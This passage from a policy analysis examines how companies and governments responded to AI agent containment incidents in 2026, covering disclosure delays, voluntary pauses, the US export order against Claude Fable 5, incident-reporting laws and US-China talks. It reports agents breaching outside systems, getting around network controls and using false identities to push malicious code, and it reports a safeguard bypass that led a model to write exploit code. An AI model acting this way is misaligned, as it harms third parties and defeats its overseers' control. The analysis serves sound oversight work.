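Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, between three and four months after they began in April. Google confirmed its May breach in September, at least 111 days after it happened. These dates do not show how much of each delay passed before anyone detected the breach and how much passed before it was reported. A regulator with the power to halt the tests could not have acted on either company's breaches until somebody found and reported them.

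Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same incident. One company's disclosure may therefore help others detect their own failures by showing them what to look for. This would be a benefit of having many centres, but it depends on the first company publishing enough detail.

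Britain's AI Security Institute was much faster. In tests from 25 to 28 July, agents took unauthorised action in the outside world in 10 of 122 runs, and the institute reported this on 4 August, within ten days of the incidents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no harm from these actions. It had deliberately allowed internet access and reduced the models' safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

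The dates of these tests support the case made by critics of polycentric governance. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' behaviour on 21 July, and the British tests began four days later. OpenAI had stopped its own tests by then, but its decision did not bind anyone else. A central authority that suspended all such tests on 21 July would have prevented the British incidents, if its order covered government laboratories as well as companies. A quick warning to everyone running similar tests might also have prevented them without an order, if heeded.

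### Companies that paused their own work

OpenAI stopped the tests on the day it traced the breach to its own agents. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. Staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Even a single company with complete authority over its models therefore needed ten days from the first alert to find and stop every version. A regulator's order would have taken at least as long to carry out, because the same staff would have had to search for the same files.

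Later pauses went further. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around network controls on 20 September, the company stopped the agent's training run and, within five days, paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

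No government or treaty conference had to approve these decisions. They are good evidence that one centre can act within days, even when this costs it money, but weaker evidence that companies will act early. Each pause followed an incident, and OpenAI had resumed its tests on 7 July after a serious warning. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to restart.

Each pause reduced only the risk from the company that made it. The danger from badly contained tests is mostly additive, since every organisation that runs them can cause its own breach. A pause by OpenAI was therefore useful on its own, but it did not reduce the risk from Anthropic, Google or the British institute.

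### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The fastest government intervention of 2026 concerned a model that, as far as anyone has shown, had not caused an incident. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models, and Anthropic responded at once by suspending both worldwide.

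The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same code.

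If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the order was a false alarm, and it would have achieved little even if the danger had been real, because anyone who wanted this ability could have used another company's model. But the evidence comes from the company that the order hurt. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic objected at the time that it had not seen evidence of a broad failure of the safeguards.

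Reversing the order took much longer than issuing it. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June and let Anthropic restore access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. During that time Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. If the order had expired after ten days, officials would have had to decide by 22 June whether the evidence still justified it.

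The episode also shows that a central authority needs an agreed way to judge how serious a failure of safeguards is, as well as the power to act. Anthropic noted that governments and companies had no such method. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a scale based on how much ability a failure gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. For the most serious failures, Anthropic proposes to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to act, and with it they might have concluded in June that this case did not meet the threshold.

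### Reporting deadlines and the delays they would have shortened

Several laws and codes now tell AI developers how soon to report an incident.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services (urgent cases: a suitable authority, such as the police) | In force |
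| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | New York State | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty |

OpenAI told the victim of the Hugging Face breach within a day of 19 July and the public within two, which would have met any of these deadlines. For the Medicare breach, it took 29 days, which would have missed all of them. The next table applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, the date by which OpenAI had recorded it.

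| Assumption | Date of notice | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 September | 83 |
| 15 days to report, as in SB 53 | 27 August | 69 |
| 5 days, as in the EU code | 17 August | 59 |
| 72 hours, as in the RAISE Act | 15 August | 57 |
| Detection on the day, then 29 days to report | 18 July | 29 |

The strictest deadline would have saved 26 days, while immediate detection would have saved 54, even if OpenAI had then taken just as long to report. Every deadline starts when the company knows about the incident, so none of them limits the time before that. This may even give a company a small reason to investigate slowly, because reaching a conclusion starts the deadline.

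The rules probably would not have applied to the Medicare breach. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach arguably fits the fourth category, but an agent that reads file names on a statistics server almost certainly does not. The EU's rules concern models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

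Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. Developers report to a Californian office under California's rule and to Brussels under the EU's code. Neither requires a developer to notify a foreign agency when its agent has entered that agency's server. To shorten the delay that Albanese complained about, a law would need to make developers notify the victim directly.

A separate American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it has occurred. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule needed to put this requirement into effect was still under White House review on 11 November, more than four years after Congress passed the law. Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure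 Security Agency (CISA), which wrote the rule, encourages companies to report voluntarily.

### Who can order a halt, and what has to happen first

Governments have narrower powers to stop a model than its developer does, and the steps they must take first differ a good deal.

| Body | What it can stop | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals, through export controls | In June 2026, nothing: the order took effect immediately |
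| European Commission | The supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | Normally a chance for the company to respond, often after a request for documents, a dialogue or an evaluation |
| Chinese regulators | A generative AI service offered to the public in China | Usually an order to correct the problem, unless the case is serious |

The Commission has had its powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company that refuses an order up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can first demand documents, open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, and evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission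 can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases.

Harm that doubled weekly would grow fourfold in ten working days, or two weeks, so the exception for urgent cases matters more than the normal procedure when a hazard is fast. Europe's process is more likely than the American one to catch a false alarm, because the company can present its evidence before it loses access to the market. If the Commerce Department had listened to Anthropic for even a few days in June, it might have narrowed or dropped the order.

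None of these powers fits the incidents in the first table very well. The agents in the Hugging Face breach ran inside OpenAI's own research systems, so the Commission had no product to withdraw. An export order could interfere with internal research, since the June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it restricts people by nationality and would not stop a test run by Americans. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the law does not provide for shutting down a model. To stop a dangerous test, a government would therefore mostly have to rely on persuading the company.

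### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. It defines a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

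These definitions are much broader than California's because they don't depend on how much harm resulted. They would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, as well as the takeover of OpenAI's internal software service that responders found on 5 July. Organisations should set up ways to shut agents down quickly, practise their response and create channels for outsiders to report problems. When something goes wrong, they should automatically stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and look for the same failure elsewhere, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

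Under the practices, organisations should also check their containment before restarting, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. This check might not have been enough in July, because OpenAI had closed the routes that the agents used before 5 July and the agents then found a different one. The new controls would probably have passed a replay. Two other provisions address this problem. Operators should assume that agents will often find flaws, and work may resume only when senior leaders accept the remaining risk. The second provision might have forced someone to explain to OpenAI's leadership what the agents had been doing.

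The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. This would have covered Australia, which was not informed. The agencies also ask organisations, after meeting any legal duties, to share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company could still argue, as OpenAI did, that it wanted to finish its investigation first. The National Law Review's contributors expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits.

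### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to super intelligence. Neither government gave the other any power over its companies.

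The channel is meant for a situation that did not arise in the incidents of 2026, in which an American company's agents enter Chinese infrastructure and the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only four days after its public disclosure, and a government that believed it was under attack might not wait that long. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases. The investor Stephen Wu replies that the real questions are whether the agreement defines an incident and who will answer at each end. The second question mattered in Australia, where OpenAI's email reached the right agency but sat in an inbox for a day and a half.

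President Trump and President Xi met again in November at a summit in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the two sides may later disagree about what they promised.

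A channel between governments can speed up reporting only once one of them knows about an incident. If a company took as long to notice a breach in China as OpenAI took with the Medicare portal, the US government would have nothing to report for almost eight weeks. The Chinese authorities might well notice first, and they could then use the channel to ask whether the intrusion was deliberate. American officials would have to find out which company's agents were responsible, and no federal law yet requires the companies to say.
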